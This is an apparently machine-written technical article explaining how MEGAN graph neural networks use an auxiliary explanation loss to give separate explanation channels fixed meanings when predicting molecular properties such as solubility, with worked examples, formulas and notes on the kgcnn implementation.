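# Explanation co-training: using auxiliary losses to give explanation channels an assigned meaning

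## What an explanation channel is and why its meaning has to be fixed

Explanation co-training is a method for training neural networks that explain their own predictions. It applies to networks that return several maps of the input with each prediction, where each map is meant to mark the parts that carried one kind of evidence. For example, if a network predicts how well a chemical dissolves in water, its designers may intend one map to mark the parts of the molecule that raise its solubility and another to mark the parts that lower it. Ordinary training does not ensure that the two maps keep these roles rather than swap them, or that they divide the evidence this way at all. Explanation co-training adds a term to the training objective to give each map its intended meaning. The method comes from work on graph neural networks, which chemists use to predict the properties of molecules.

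### A molecule as a graph

Menthol, the compound that gives peppermint its smell, has a ring of six carbon atoms with three groups attached: a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom with a hydrogen atom), a methyl group (one carbon) and an isopropyl group (three carbons). Chemists usually state solubility in water as log S, the base-ten logarithm of the highest concentration that water can hold, in moles per litre. A model performs regression when it predicts a number such as log S, and classification when it picks a label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic".

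In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. *Graph neural networks for materials science and chemistry* (Reiser, Neubert and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard way to represent a molecule as a graph, in which atoms become nodes and chemical bonds become edges. Without its hydrogen atoms, which chemists often leave out, menthol has eleven nodes and eleven edges. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes its atom, such as its element, charge and number of bonds.

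A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable quantities, its weights. Most graph neural networks in chemistry work by message passing. In each round, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and combines the total with its own list of numbers to form a new list:

m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w, e_vw)

new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here h_v is the list at node v, the sum runs over the neighbours w of v, and e_vw describes the bond between v and w. Training sets the weights of the functions M and U. All nodes share these functions (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*), so one trained network can process graphs of any size.

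In a simplified version without weights, each carbon starts with the list (1, 0) and the oxygen with (0, 1), and in each round every node adds its neighbours' lists to its own. After one round, the carbon bonded to the hydroxyl group has (3, 1), the sum of its own list and those of two ring carbons and the oxygen. The ring carbon between it and the methyl-bearing carbon has (3, 0), which doesn't yet include the oxygen. After the second round, this carbon has (10, 1). No atom of menthol is more than four bonds from the oxygen, so after four rounds every node's list includes a contribution from the oxygen.

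After the last round, a pooling step, often a sum, merges the lists of all nodes into one list for the whole molecule, and further layers use that list to predict solubility. By then, each node's list describes both its atom and the atom's surroundings. A high score on the oxygen node therefore applies to the oxygen together with its surroundings, and an explanation that scores nodes can't separate the two.

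Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Regression usually uses the mean squared error, where a prediction of −3 for a molecule with a measured value of −2.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The training procedure calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. An auxiliary loss is a second quantity that the designers add to this prediction loss, multiplied by a factor that sets its influence. Many settings of the weights can predict about equally well, so an auxiliary loss can steer training towards those that also have some other property, sometimes with little reduction in accuracy.

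### Explanations that score parts of the input

A plain graph network predicts a solubility for menthol without indicating which atoms mattered. The most common remedy is an attribution, which gives every part of the input a score. When the scores lie between 0 and 1, the attribution acts as a mask over the graph, and each node's score is called its node importance. A value near 1 marks the hydroxyl oxygen as important for the prediction, and a value near 0 marks it as negligible.

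Post-hoc methods compute such scores after a network has been trained. GNNExplainer, a well-known example, takes the network and one input graph and searches for a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction. In *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) take a more direct approach, masking one chemical group at a time and recording how much the prediction changes.

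Self-explaining networks produce the explanation and the prediction together. In many of them, the explanation mask takes part in the calculation, so a node with low importance contributes little to the output. The mask then depends on the same weights as the rest of the network, and a loss can shape it during training. Explanation co-training relies on this property, but the property alone does not make the mask meaningful. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that a separate structure for contributions may still encode spurious correlations unless the designers constrain it.

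Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people. If a network estimates menthol's solubility from the number of atoms, a mask on the hydroxyl group is unfaithful, even though it would look right to any chemist. A mask that shows the network relying on an accidental pattern in the dataset is faithful, but may look like nonsense to the same chemist. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, and that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs checking. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding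 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, constructed graphs of red and blue nodes in which a self-explaining graph network must determine whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains exactly one green and one violet node, which carry no information about the answer. The network can still reach perfect accuracy with an explanation mask that marks the green node for one answer and the violet node for the other. The part of the network that computes the mask has access to the whole graph, so it can compare the red and blue counts and encode the answer in its choice of node. The predicting part then decodes it.

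Azzolin and colleagues also deliberately trained three existing architectures on four datasets to output irrelevant masks of this sort. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the masks matched the planted ones with an F1 score (a measure of overlap) above 92 per cent, while average accuracy dropped by at most two percentage points. These classifiers had a single mask, so the result does not carry over directly to regression with several masks, but it does show that accurate predictions are not enough to infer that a mask is meaningful.

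### Why one mask is too little for regression

Even a faithful mask can leave out what a chemist most wants to know. Wu and colleagues applied their masking method to a molecule with the same four parts as menthol. Their model explained about 93 per cent of the variance in solubility on held-out molecules. In it, the hydroxyl group raised the predicted solubility, while the methyl group, the isopropyl group and the carbon ring lowered it, more so the more carbon atoms they had. This agrees with textbook chemistry, in which water molecules attract hydroxyl groups because these are polar, meaning that their electric charge is unevenly spread, while carbon rings and chains are nonpolar.

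A motif is a small recurring pattern of connected nodes, such as a ring or a hydroxyl group. Its polarity is the direction, up or down, in which it moves the predicted value, which is unrelated to the electrical polarity of a chemical group. A single mask with values between 0 and 1 cannot show polarity. Menthol's ring and hydroxyl group both matter, so both receive high scores, although they move predicted solubility in opposite directions. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi et al., 2023) uses solubility to make this point and argues that single-mask explanations are insufficient for regression.

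A chemist who wants a more soluble compound can use signed effects to choose which groups to change. Wu and colleagues replaced the methyl group of their molecule with other groups and compared the new predictions with each group's average effect across the dataset. Of the 14 replacements with a higher average effect than methyl, 13 raised the predicted solubility, and of the three with a lower average effect, two reduced it. An unsigned mask would mark both the ring and the hydroxyl group as important without showing which to keep.

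This is less of a problem in classification, because a classifier has a separate output for each label, so a mask for the output "toxic" is easy to read as evidence for toxicity. A regression model for solubility has one output, which evidence can raise or lower. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a post-hoc technique that passes shares of a prediction back through a network's layers. One variant passes back only positive shares. It gives informative results in classification, where the aim is to find support for the predicted class, but it discards opposing evidence, which in regression often has a physical meaning.

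One solution is to allow negative scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each input feature a signed share of the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline input. The shares add up to exactly that difference, and a node's score is the sum of its features' shares. However, opposite contributions cancel in this sum, so an atom with one feature contributing +0.4 and another contributing −0.4 scores zero, the same as an atom with no influence.

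The other way is to have more than one mask. An explanation channel is one of several explanation outputs of a model, here a mask over the input graph that is meant to carry one kind of evidence. For regression two channels suffice, one for evidence that the value is lower and one for evidence that it is higher. "Lower" and "higher" need a point of comparison, and the designers set one, usually the average of the target values in the training data. With invented numbers, the masks for menthol might look like this:

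| Part of the molecule | Effect on predicted solubility | Single mask | Channel for lower values | Channel for higher values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxyl group | raises it | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Carbon ring | lowers it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Isopropyl group | lowers it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Methyl group | lowers it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Channels also let a node score high for both solubility and insolubility. The ring carbon that holds the hydroxyl group belongs to both an insoluble ring and a soluble alcohol. Two masks can represent both contributions, while a signed score would give only their net effect.

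### A label that the prediction loss does not enforce

Signed scores have one clear advantage over channels, which is that their sign follows from the arithmetic, whereas somebody chose the channel labels "lower" and "higher" in the table. A channel's assigned meaning is the interpretation that the designers fix for it before training (called the "intended interpretation" in the papers on MEGAN). Nothing in a network trained only to predict solubility corresponds to this meaning.

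The prediction loss does not determine which channel shows which part of a molecule. Suppose a network has two identically built channels, and after training the hydroxyl group appears in channel A and the carbon parts in channel B. If we swap the weights of the two channels, along with their connections to the later layers, the network does the same calculations in a different order and predicts the same solubility for every molecule. The prediction loss is therefore equal for both arrangements, and the random starting weights decide which one training reaches. Teufel, Torresi and colleagues observed this in the 2022 version of *MEGAN*. Networks they trained without further guidance often found the right motifs, but the match between motifs and channels was "arbitrary".

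A swap is also the mildest failure. The prediction loss would not penalize a network that put large groups in one channel and small ones in the other, or that spread every group over both, as long as the later layers could still predict the solubility.

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead. In a network with swapped channels, each mask may mark exactly the atoms the network used, but a chemist who trusted the labels would draw the wrong conclusion about every group in the molecule. A channel's assigned meaning also includes the direction in which the marked atoms act, which faithfulness doesn't guarantee, so something in training has to enforce it.

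Explanation co-training fixes each channel's meaning with an auxiliary loss computed from the masks alone. This loss trains each channel to solve a simplified version of the prediction task. In regression, each channel does this only on the training examples that fit its assigned meaning. Teufel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany introduced the method in 2022 as part of MEGAN, a multi-channel graph network.

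## How a network predicts through several explanation channels

MEGAN (multi-explanation graph attention network) takes a graph and, in a single pass, calculates a prediction and the importance of every node and edge in each explanation channel. The designers choose the number of channels, K, independently of the task, using two for solubility. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) still relies on this design, using the motifs that a trained MEGAN highlights to steer a generator of new graphs.

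### Attention heads and edge importances

In a network with attention, each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages, and the network calculates the weights from the nodes themselves. The component that calculates one set of weights is an attention head. MEGAN has L layers, and each layer has K heads with the same structure but separate weights, one head for each explanation channel. A bond enters the network as two directed edges, one each way. A head gives the edge from node j to node i a score:

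s_ij = a · LeakyReLU(W [h_i ‖ h_j ‖ u_ij])

Here h_i and h_j are the current lists of numbers at the two nodes, known as node embeddings. The list u_ij describes the bond, and the sign ‖ joins lists end to end. Training sets the matrix W and the list a. The function LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The head then converts the scores into attention weights and averages the messages:

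α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_j′ exp(s_ij′)

new h_i = f(Σ_j α_ij W′ h_j)

Both sums run over the neighbours of i, W′ is a second matrix, and f is a simple nonlinear function.

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) introduced this type of head, called GATv2, in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* to fix a flaw in the older graph attention network, GAT. GAT applies the vector a before the nonlinear function, so its score depends on the sum of a term from node i and a term from node j. The neighbour with the largest j term therefore ranks first for every node. In a lookup task where each node had to find the partner with the same label, GAT with one head failed to fit even the training data, while GATv2 with one head reached 100 per cent accuracy. A MEGAN channel has only one head in each layer, so a channel built on GAT's score could not compensate with extra heads.

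MEGAN uses the scores a second time, to build the explanation. For each edge and each channel k, it adds up the scores from all layers and applies the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

e_ij,k = σ(s_ij(1,k) + … + s_ij(L,k))

The term s_ij(l,k) is the score from head k of layer l, and e_ij,k is the edge importance. The formula uses the raw scores because attention weights only measure a neighbour's importance relative to the same node's other neighbours. In ethanol, a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, the oxygen has only one neighbour, so that neighbour's attention weight is 1 whatever its score, but the importance of the edge between them can still be low.

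After each layer, MEGAN merges the results of the K heads into one embedding per node, which it passes to all K heads of the next layer. In 2022, Teufel and colleagues concatenated the results, while the 2023 version averages them. The MEGAN implementation in the open-source library kgcnn supports both methods.

### From edges to nodes

A node importance is the product of two factors and an optional third:

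v_ik = t_ik · p_ik · M_ik

The factor p_ik is the average importance of node i's edges in channel k. kgcnn's implementation averages the mean over incoming edges with the mean over outgoing edges, so both directions of a bond count equally. The factor t_ik comes from a small network that takes the final embedding of node i and returns K numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose that in one channel for ethanol, the bond between carbon and oxygen has importance 0.8 and the bond between the carbons 0.2. Then p is 0.8 for the oxygen, 0.5 for the middle carbon and 0.2 for the outer carbon. If t is 0.75, 0.4 and 0.05 in the same order, the node importances are the products p × t, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.01. Neither factor exceeds 1, so a node's importance is high only if both p, which comes from its bonds, and t, which comes from its own embedding, are high.

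M is the suppression mask, a table with one number between 0 and 1 for each node and channel. Normally every entry is 1 and M has no effect. After training, researchers can remove a channel from the prediction by setting all its entries to 0, which leaves the node embeddings and the other channels unchanged. A more common way to remove part of a graph is to set the input features of its nodes to zero. However, as Teufel and colleagues point out, zero may be an ordinary value for a feature, and the network then receives a different node rather than no node.

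### Masks as weights in the prediction

To make a prediction, MEGAN has to combine the node embeddings into one list for the whole graph. It does this K times, using each channel's node importances as weights:

h(k) = Σ_i v_ik h_i

h = h(1) ‖ h(2) ‖ … ‖ h(K)

ŷ = F(h)

Every channel takes a weighted sum of the same final node embeddings h_i, and only the weights v_ik differ. F is the final prediction network, a stack of ordinary layers, and ŷ is the prediction. In regression, kgcnn's implementation adds the reference value y_c to the output of F, so F only has to learn each molecule's difference from the reference. In the 2022 solubility model, each head of the last layer produced 25 numbers per atom. Joining the outputs of the two heads end to end gave each atom 50 numbers, so with two channels h had 100 numbers.

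The table continues the ethanol example, with invented embeddings of two numbers and rounded importances.

| Atom | Final embedding | Importance in channel 1 | Importance in channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer carbon | (0, 5) | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Middle carbon | (5, 5) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Oxygen | (5, 0) | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Channel 1 gives h(1) = 0.4 · (0, 5) + 0.2 · (5, 5) = (1, 3), and channel 2 gives h(2) = 0.2 · (5, 5) + 0.6 · (5, 0) = (4, 1). The joined list h is (1, 3, 4, 1). Suppose F subtracts the second number of h(1), adds the first number of h(2), and does not use the other two numbers. The prediction is then y_c − 3 + 4 = y_c + 1.

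In MEGAN, the weighted sums are the only path from the graph to F, so removing a channel can change the prediction, whereas deleting a post-hoc mask leaves it unchanged. If the suppression mask removes channel 2 from the example, the prediction falls from y_c + 1 to y_c − 3. If it removes both channels, h is all zeros for every molecule, so all molecules get the same prediction.

The masks also take part in training. A small change in one node importance changes the prediction at the rate

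∂ŷ/∂v_ik = h_i · ∂F/∂h(k)

where the last term describes how sensitive F is to each number in h(k). For the oxygen in channel 2 this rate is (5, 0) · (1, 0) = 5, so raising its importance from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the prediction by 0.5. The prediction loss therefore adjusts the masks along with everything else, even though nobody has told the network which atoms to mark.

A node's importance is the fraction of its embedding that enters the sum. Because embeddings differ in size, this fraction does not necessarily measure how much the node contributes. A node with importance 0.1 and embedding (50, 0) adds as much to h(k) as a node with importance 1 and embedding (5, 0). The output of F may also not depend on some of the numbers F receives, as in the example.

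### What a node's embedding contains

MEGAN applies the masks after message passing has mixed information from surrounding atoms into each atom's embedding. The 2022 solubility model had five layers, so an embedding could include information from atoms up to five bonds away. A mask that selects only the ring carbons of menthol can therefore pass on information about the hydroxyl group, which is a problem when the channels are supposed to rely on separate evidence.

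The same mixing lets a network treat one chemical group differently in different places. *Mitigating Molecular Aggregation in Drug Discovery with Predictive Insights from Explainable AI* (Sturm, Teufel and colleagues, 2023) trained MEGAN to recognize molecules that clump together in solution and cause false positives in drug screening. The paper compared several hydroxypyridines, which are rings of five carbons and a nitrogen with a hydroxyl group attached. The network marked the hydroxyl group as evidence for clumping when it sat on the carbon next to the nitrogen, and as evidence against clumping when it sat elsewhere on the ring. The input features of a hydroxyl oxygen hardly reveal its position, but its embedding can, because message passing brings in information from the nitrogen. The difference also makes chemical sense, since in quantum-chemical calculations two molecules of the first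 kind formed two hydrogen bonds with each other, while those with the hydroxyl group elsewhere formed only one.

Teufel and Friederich (2024), in *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, found a similar effect when they grouped the motifs that MEGAN had marked in a solubility dataset. Amine groups (a nitrogen with two hydrogens) fell into two clusters, one for those at the ends of carbon chains and one for those attached to aromatic rings. Teufel and Friederich attributed the split to neighbourhood information in the embeddings and considered it desirable for molecules, since a group's effect depends on what it is attached to.

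Because all channels sum the same node embeddings, they are also tied to each other during training. Suppose a training step would improve h(1) by changing the oxygen's embedding. The same step changes h(2) wherever channel 2 gives the oxygen some weight. To loosen this tie, Teufel and Friederich gave each channel its own projection network g(k), which converts the pooled list h(k) into a new and much longer list:

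z(k) = g(k)(h(k))

Training can now change how the network represents channel 1 by adjusting g(1) without changing the node embeddings. The projection also scales every z(k) to length 1, so the angle between two lists can measure how similar two marked motifs are. The extension, called MEGAN2, predicted about as accurately as the original on a synthetic dataset.

### Why the channels are interchangeable

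Nothing so far distinguishes channel 1 from channel 2 except the number. The following argument makes this exact for two channels and averaged heads. Take any trained network A and build a network B from it with three changes. First, exchange the weights of the two heads in every layer. Second, exchange the two outputs of the small network that computes t. Third, exchange the two blocks of weights with which F reads h(1) and h(2). Then compare the two networks on the same graph:

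1. In the first layer, head 1 of B calculates what head 2 of A calculates, and the reverse. The average of the two heads is the same in A and B, so both networks pass the same node embeddings to the second layer. The same reasoning applies to every later layer.
2. The scores of the heads have changed places, so the edge importances of B are those of A with the channels exchanged. The same holds for their averages p.
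3. The factors t have changed places too, because the final node embeddings are the same and B has exchanged the two outputs. Every node importance of channel 1 in A is now in channel 2 of B, and vice versa.
4. The pooled lists h(1) and h(2) have therefore changed places as well.
5. The first layer of F calculates W₁h(1) + W₂h(2) in A, where W₁ and W₂ are the two blocks of weights. In B it calculates W₂h(2) + W₁h(1), which is the same sum. All later layers receive the same numbers, and the predictions are equal.

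In the ethanol example, h becomes (4, 1, 1, 3). F now adds the first number of the first pair and subtracts the second number of the second pair, and the prediction is again y_c + 1. If the heads' results are concatenated instead of averaged, B must also reorder the weights applied to the node embeddings, but the argument is otherwise unchanged. The projection networks of MEGAN2 also make no difference, since B can exchange them too.

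A and B give the same prediction for every graph, so they have the same prediction loss on any dataset, and more data cannot distinguish them. They also have the same sparsity loss, a penalty on total node importance that keeps the masks small, because swapping channels does not change the total. K channels can be arranged in K! ways with the same losses, which is 6 ways for three channels and 24 for four.

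Training does not favour either arrangement. It starts from random weights, and A's starting weights are exactly as likely as the same weights with the channels exchanged. From the exchanged start, the same training steps lead to the exchanged result. If the two channels separate evidence for higher values from evidence for lower values, each channel is equally likely to carry the evidence for higher values, which is why Teufel and colleagues found the matching arbitrary.

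Classification has the same gap. The model of Sturm and colleagues had two channels and two classes, but F uses both channels to compute each class probability, so neither channel is tied to a particular class.

### One channel can carry both directions

The symmetry argument concerns which channel gets which label, but the prediction loss does not even require a division into raising and lowering evidence. If F is linear, with a list of weights w_k for each channel and a constant c, the prediction splits into one term for each node and channel:

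ŷ = c + Σ_i Σ_k v_ik (w_k · h_i)

A node importance v_ik is never negative, so the direction of a node's effect depends only on the sign of w_k · h_i. This sign can differ between nodes in the same channel, and the mask does not show it.

In the ethanol example, all the evidence could instead go into channel 1, with importances 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 for the outer carbon, the middle carbon and the oxygen, leaving channel 2 empty. If F adds the first number of h(1) and subtracts the second, the outer carbon contributes 0.4 · (0 − 5) = −2, the middle carbon 0, and the oxygen 0.6 · (5 − 0) = 3. The prediction is still y_c + 1, and each atom has the same total effect as in the original network, but channel 1 now marks both the atom that lowers the prediction and the atom that raises it.

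When F has more than one layer, a channel's direction can also vary from molecule to molecule. For example, F might add channel 1's numbers when channel 2's are small and subtract them when channel 2's are large. Designers could prevent this by building fixed signs into F, but MEGAN leaves F unrestricted and assigns the directions through the explanation loss.

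## The auxiliary loss and the examples it is computed on

The explanation loss makes the channels distinguishable by giving each one its own training targets. It reduces every channel to one number per graph, the channel sum, which is the total of the channel's node importances:

S_k = Σ_i v_ik

In the ethanol example, channel 1's importances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0 sum to 0.6, and channel 2's importances of 0.0, 0.2 and 0.6 sum to 0.8. The explanation loss compares these channel sums with targets that depend on the true value or class of the graph. The loss does not use the prediction network F or the pooled embeddings, so training can lower it only by changing how much of the graph a channel marks. If a mask gave 1 to every node of certain motifs and 0 to all other nodes, its channel sum would be the number of marked nodes. Teufel and colleagues therefore describe the task as K separate "subgraph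 counting problems".

### Regression: each channel learns from one side of the reference value

The regression form needs exactly two channels, a negative one for evidence of a value below the reference value y_c and a positive one for evidence of a value above it. The reference value is usually the training mean.

Training processes the data in batches of B graphs. The true value y_b of each graph b in the batch determines which channel the loss applies to:

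- If y_b is below y_c, the loss compares only the negative channel's sum with a target.
- If y_b is above y_c, it compares only the positive channel's sum with a target.
- If y_b equals y_c, neither channel has a target.

The target T_b is meant to grow with the distance between y_b and y_c. If S_b is the sum of the channel that the rule selects for graph b, the loss is half the mean squared error:

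L_exp = 1/(2B) · Σ_b (S_b − T_b)²

Suppose the reference value for solubility is −3 and menthol's log S is −2.5. Menthol is slightly more soluble than average, so it trains the positive channel with a small target. Its ring and two carbon groups lower its solubility, but the negative channel has no target on menthol. That channel must learn about carbon rings from molecules with log S below −3, and the same weights then compute its mask for menthol.

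With a reference value of −2, menthol would train the negative channel instead. The kgcnn documentation warns that different reference values lead to different explanations, and recommends a value near the middle of the expected range. The mean is also useful because the total distance of training examples above it equals the total distance of those below it. If targets are proportional to distance, both channels therefore have the same total target over the training set, even when one side has far more examples. The median would give both channels the same number of examples.

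The rule also breaks the symmetry between the channels. Suppose a graph below the reference value has a target of 4, and the network's negative channel sums to 4 on it while the positive channel is empty. Swapping the two channels leaves the prediction and the total node importance unchanged, but it empties the negative channel, so the graph's squared error rises from 0 to 16.

### The printed formula and the published code

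The formula that Teufel and colleagues printed in 2022, and again in 2023, does not use the distance from the reference value. It selects the channels in the same way, but reads:

L_exp = 1/(2B) · Σ_b (S_b − y_c − y_b)²

The target here is y_c + y_b. With a reference value of 0 and a true value of −2, the term for the graph is (S_b + 2)². A channel sum cannot be negative, so the term is smallest when the negative channel is empty. It equals 4 there and rises to 16 at a channel sum of 2. Training on this formula would therefore empty the negative channel on the graphs that are supposed to determine what it marks. True values above 0 cause no problem in this example, because y_c + y_b then equals the distance between the true value and the reference value.

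Other reference values can make both channels fail. The MEGAN solubility experiments use AqSolDB, which contains about 10,000 compounds with log S values from about −14 to +3, according to Teufel and Friederich. If y_c is −3, then y_c + y_b is zero or negative throughout this range, and the printed formula is smallest when both channels are empty on every molecule. Correcting the formula requires changing one sign in each case. The error should be S_b − y_c + y_b for graphs below the reference value and S_b + y_c − y_b for graphs above it.

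The implementation in kgcnn does use the distance, and scales it:

T_b = m · |y_b − y_c| / (R/2)

R is the width of the range in which the designers expect the true values to lie, and m is a multiplier with a default of 10. For a range from −3 to 3, a reference value of 0 and the default multiplier, the two versions compare as follows:

| True value | Channel trained | Best channel sum under the printed formula | Target in kgcnn |
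|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | negative | 0 | 6.67 |
| −1 | negative | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | none | – | – |
| +1 | positive | 1 | 3.33 |
| +2 | positive | 2 | 6.67 |

The scaling is necessary because a channel sum adds up one number between 0 and 1 for each node, so it cannot exceed the number of nodes. Without scaling, a property with values in the thousands would have targets that no molecule's channel sum could reach, while one with values in the thousandths would leave the masks almost empty. Even with scaling, the target can be too high for a small graph. If R is 17, y_c is −3 and ethanol's log S is +1, the target is 10 · 4 / 8.5 = 4.7, but ethanol has only three nodes, so its channel sum stays below 3.

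The multiplier therefore affects how much of a graph the masks cover. *MEGAN* introduced a synthetic dataset of graphs with coloured nodes and values between about −3 and 3. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* describes two of its motifs: a blue star of four nodes, which lowers the value by 2, and a blue ring of three nodes, which lowers it by 1. With a multiplier of 10, a graph whose only motif is the star has a target of about 6.67, which the negative channel can reach only by marking other nodes as well. With a multiplier of 5, the target is 3.33, or an average importance of 0.83 on the star's four nodes. The ring's target would be 1.67, or an average of 0.56 on its three nodes. An example in the older Keras package by Teufel and colleagues uses this range with a multiplier of 5. Since the group's package already had a range, a reference value and a multiplier as settings, the printed formula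 is probably a misprint rather than a description of the training code.

kgcnn applies the rule about sides by multiplying both the target and the channel sum by 1 for the selected channel and by 0 for the other, so the unselected channel has zero error and no influence on the update. The code also replaces the squared error with the absolute error |S_b − T_b|. With squared error, a graph 5 away from its target affects the update ten times as strongly as one 0.5 away, so graphs with unreachable targets have a large influence. With absolute error, both graphs affect the update equally.

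This code is a port of MEGAN to a general library, and it may differ in other ways from the code behind the published experiments. At least one difference looks like an error. When the explanation loss is on, the port overwrites the prediction with the channel sums and returns those instead. The explanation loss is off by default, so ordinary use does not trigger the problem. The port is good evidence for how the group scaled the targets, but not for how the complete training procedure worked.

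### Classification: every example trains every channel

For classification, the number of channels equals the number of classes C, and each channel's assigned meaning is "evidence for this class". The loss is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no question. If p is the estimated probability of "yes" and t is 1 when the correct answer is yes and 0 when it is no, then

BCE(t, p) = −t · ln p − (1 − t) · ln(1 − p)

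A confident correct answer costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong answer costs a lot. In the formula of Teufel and colleagues, the explanation loss averages this cost over all graphs and all channels:

L_exp = 1/(C·B) · Σ_b Σ_c BCE(t_bc, p_bc)

Here t_bc is 1 if graph b belongs to class c. The formula uses every graph to train every channel. A toxic molecule trains the "toxic" channel towards a high sum and the "not toxic" channel towards a low one, and a harmless molecule does the reverse. However, the accompanying text says that each channel uses only the examples that fit its assigned meaning, and *Generating Graphs for a Reason* repeats this description.

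The formula is the more sensible version. If the "toxic" channel trained only on toxic molecules, every label would be positive, and the channel could reach a low loss by marking as much of every molecule as possible. Including harmless molecules prevents this, because a high sum on them raises the loss. Regression can work without examples from the other side because its targets vary from graph to graph, so a mask that covers everything will usually give the wrong value for most graphs.

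Cross-entropy needs a probability, but a channel sum can be far above 1. In kgcnn, a shifted sigmoid converts one into the other:

p = σ(S − 10) = 1/(1 + exp(10 − S))

The shift is the same setting as the multiplier in regression and defaults to 10, so a sum of 10 gives a probability of one half.

| Channel sum | Probability p | Loss if the graph belongs to the class | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
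| 0 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.0 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.0 |

The two loss columns differ greatly at low sums. Each additional marked node in the correct class's channel lowers the loss until the sum is well above 10. In a wrong class's channel, a sum of 5 adds almost no loss, so this loss does little to remove moderate amounts of importance from that channel.

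The shift also has to suit the size of the graphs. In the data that *Generating Graphs for a Reason* uses to predict whether compounds cause mutations, the median molecule has 16 atoms, not counting hydrogen. A nitro group, a well-known cause of mutations, has three. With a shift of 10, a channel that marks only a nitro group has a sum of at most 3 and therefore a loss of at least 7. To reach a probability above one half, it would have to mark more than 10 of the median molecule's 16 atoms.

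*Generating Graphs for a Reason* also tests its trained models by measuring how well a channel's sum alone shows whether a graph lies on that channel's side of the target. It applies this test to regression models too, and calls it the approximation task of the co-training. That description fits the classification loss better than the regression formula, which gives a channel no target for graphs on the other side.

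### The total loss and the sparsity loss

The explanation loss is one of three terms:

L_total = L_pred + γ · L_exp + β · L_sparsity

The weight γ sets the influence of the explanation loss, and β sets that of the sparsity loss. The MEGAN papers of 2022 and 2023 and *Generating Graphs for a Reason* use the letters this way, but Teufel and Friederich swap them in their 2024 paper. They also add a fourth term, a contrastive loss with the weight μ. It makes the list z(k) for a graph similar to the list that the network computes from a slightly altered mask of the same graph, and dissimilar to the lists for the other graphs in the batch.

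The sparsity loss is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all node importances. No importance is negative, so for one graph this is simply the total of its channel sums:

L_sparsity = Σ_k S_k

Both auxiliary losses therefore act on the channel sums. The explanation loss moves one sum toward its target, and the sparsity loss lowers all of them. In regression, the sparsity loss is the only auxiliary loss that acts on the unselected channel. For menthol with a reference value of −3, it lowers the ring's importance in the negative channel, and only the prediction loss can counteract this.

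A short calculation shows how the two weights interact in the selected channel. Suppose the sparsity loss is also an average over the batch, and leave out the prediction loss. The terms for one graph that depend on the selected channel's sum S are then

(γ/2) · (S − T)² + β · S

Setting the derivative γ(S − T) + β to zero gives S = T − β/γ, as long as this is not negative. With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, the best sum is 0.1 below the target. With γ = 0.5 and the same β, it is 0.2 below.

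With kgcnn's absolute error, raising S by 1 when it is below the target lowers the explanation term by γ and raises the sparsity term by β, so the best sum is exactly T if γ is larger than β, and 0 if β is larger. A sparsity weight that only shrinks the masks under the other version of the loss can therefore empty them under this one. In a real network, the prediction loss also affects the best sum, because the network needs some nodes in the masks to predict accurately.

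### One update or two

The MEGAN papers describe the training procedure in two ways that don't quite agree. According to Teufel and colleagues, each training step has two parts. An explanation step computes the explanation loss and updates the weights, and a prediction step then computes the prediction with the new weights and updates them again. If θ stands for all weights of the network and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the two parts are, without the sparsity loss,

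θ′ = θ − η · γ · ∇L_exp(θ)

θ″ = θ′ − η · ∇L_pred(θ′)

where ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. The same papers also give the total loss above and derive the gradients from it, which implies a single update:

θ″ = θ − η · ∇L_total(θ)

The kgcnn documentation still refers to an "explanation-only train step", but the code adds the explanation loss to the model's other losses and makes one update.

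With these plain formulas, the two schemes differ little when the learning rate is small, because the two-part scheme evaluates the second gradient at only slightly different weights. The difference can matter more with Adam, the optimizer used in the examples of both packages by Teufel and colleagues. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running average of its recent size. If the explanation step had its own Adam optimizer, multiplying the loss by γ would scale the gradient and its average size by the same factor, so γ would almost cancel out. When both steps share one optimizer, γ cancels only partially, and in a summed loss it still weights its term against the others. A value of γ that works well under one scheme may therefore need adjustment under the other.

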